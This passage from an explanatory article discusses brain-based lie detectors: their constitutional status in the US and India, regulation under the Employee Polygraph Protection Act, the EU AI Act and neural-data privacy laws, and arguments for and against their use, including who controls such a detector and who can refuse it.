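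A brain-based belief detector is useful only because it reveals a person's thoughts. This makes it different from a blood test for alcohol, which measures something that is in a driver's blood whatever he thinks, even though both tests measure the body without requiring the suspect to speak. If a suspect refuses to say whether he has been to a warehouse, and a brain scan shows that he believes he has, the police have obtained the answer he refused to give.

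In *Schmerber*, the Supreme Court remarked that forcing someone to take a test of guilt based on bodily responses would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment". Kraft and Giordano think this passage has serious implications for brain scans. The remark suggests that the Court would treat a forced lie detector test as testimony, but the Court did not have to decide that question.

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, might also apply. The Supreme Court has ruled against surgery on a suspect to recover evidence and against using a heat sensor on a home without a warrant. Kraft and Giordano cite an argument by Richard Boire that a head deserves more protection than a home, so the police should need consent as well as a warrant. But in 2013 the Court allowed the police to take DNA from people they arrest, partly because DNA helps show how dangerous they are.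 A government could make a similar argument for brain scans.

India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that using brain scans in court without the suspect's consent was unconstitutional. In 2008, an Indian court had convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé, relying heavily on an EEG test that supposedly showed she had experienced the crime. Another court later released her on bail because the evidence was insufficient. Sharma had agreed to the test. But requiring consent gives little protection to someone who cannot safely refuse, and the Carnegie Council notes that suspects may agree to avoid a harsh interrogation.

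With present technology, the police would need a suspect's help anyway. Laken had Semrau practise on a computer until he followed the instructions properly, and after two 16-minute scans Semrau was too tired to read all the questions easily. A court could order a suspect into a scanner but could not make them concentrate. A judge might punish people who spoil their scans, but that threat would pressure suspects to give evidence against themselves. If researchers built a detector that worked without cooperation, only the law would protect suspects.

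### Rules on lie detectors and brain data

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie detector test, and from punishing an employee who refuses one. It does not apply to government employers. The Act's definition of a lie detector includes polygraphs and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. The company No Lie MRI nevertheless told potential clients that the Act did not cover its scans, because they measure the brain directly instead of bodily responses such as sweating. Brain scans may face tighter limits than polygraphs, because the Act's exceptions for certain private employers, such as security firms, allow only polygraph tests.

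The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that police or migration authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk. A classifier used to detect lies from brain scans would probably count. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, but the Act does not itself authorise their use. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

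France has stricter rules. A 2011 law restricted brain imaging to medicine, research and expert evidence in court, and a 2021 amendment excluded functional imaging, including fMRI, from that evidence.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require informed consent, but it is not legally binding.

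Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In the US, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025. The MIND Act, introduced in the US Senate that year, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to regulate such data.

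The state laws mainly restrict businesses, so they would do little to stop the police from scanning a suspect. California's definition of neural data also excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. It would cover feelings that a company inferred from a scan of a customer's brain, but not the same feelings if the company used a language model to infer them from the customer's emails.

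### The case for a reliable detector

Some supporters hope that a reliable detector would help people cooperate. Two rivals may both intend to keep an agreement, yet fail to reach one because neither can prove its sincerity. A detector could supply that proof if both sides trusted it. Each would worry that the other had tampered with it or trained its negotiators to beat it, so they would probably have to build and inspect it together. Even then, a negotiator could sincerely make a promise that their government secretly planned to break.

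A detector could also clear innocent people. Smith told PBS that he took the test so he could tell McQueen's family and the prosecutor that he had not killed McQueen. Without a detector, someone in his position may spend years in prison with no way to prove that they are telling the truth.

Another proposal is to test people who hold great power, including those who build advanced AI. One supporter suggests asking AI researchers whether they are spies, and whether they would respect democratic values if AI gave them great power. The first question has a factual answer, but spies are rare, so most of the people flagged would probably be innocent. The supporter therefore suggests using the results to decide whom to investigate. To answer the second question, people must predict their own behaviour, so someone could answer sincerely and still abuse the power once they had it.

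### The case against

philosophybear, who built the text classifier for the Miami statements, expects lie detection to shift power toward people who already have it. Governments and large employers have more data than ordinary people and can act on the results, while the people they judge may have no way to appeal or even to learn why the model flagged them. Ordinary people could, in theory, use a language model to check what politicians say, since there are many recorded speeches to train it on.

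The blogger also warns that lie detection could help almost any political system stay in power. Under a dictatorship, opponents of the government can often stay safe by pretending to support it. If officials could identify them, the government could remove them before they had done anything. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that the ethicist Paul Wolpe objects more generally that brain-based lie detection raises a new and unsettling question about privacy inside one's own skull.

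A detector might also work better on some people than on others. Given pairs of statements, each containing one lie, philosophybear's classifier picked out the lie in 93% of women's pairs and 82% of men's. The gap between white and Black speakers was about as large. Both differences could be due to chance in such a small sample, but a real difference of that size would matter a great deal in court.

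Officials may also rely on a detector before it is accurate enough. Henry Greely told Healthline that even a method better than the polygraph would not be good enough for important decisions. He said DNA evidence became widely accepted only after two national scientific reports and a programme to set standards and accredit laboratories.

### Who controls it, and who can refuse?

Supporters and critics make different assumptions about how people would use a detector.

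| Use | Who controls the detector | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements between rivals | Both sides together | Either side, though this may end the negotiations |
| Clearing the innocent | An independent examiner, with both sides able to observe | The defendant, without the jury finding out |
| Checking the powerful | A body that they do not control | Nobody who wants to keep the position |
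| What critics expect | Governments and large employers | Mostly people who are already powerful |

The right to refuse would be hard to protect if the detector worked. Honest people would have reason to take the test, so others might assume that anyone who refused had something to hide. A judge can stop a jury from hearing about a refusal, but voters and business partners could still draw their own conclusions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act deals with this problem by prohibiting most private employers from asking workers to take a test.

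People who want to test the powerful need the opposite rule, under which anyone who refused a test would lose their position. A country could have both rules, protecting ordinary employees who refuse while requiring tests for a few senior posts. But the people in those posts would often have a lot of influence over whether to adopt the requirement, who ran the tests and what the examiners could ask.
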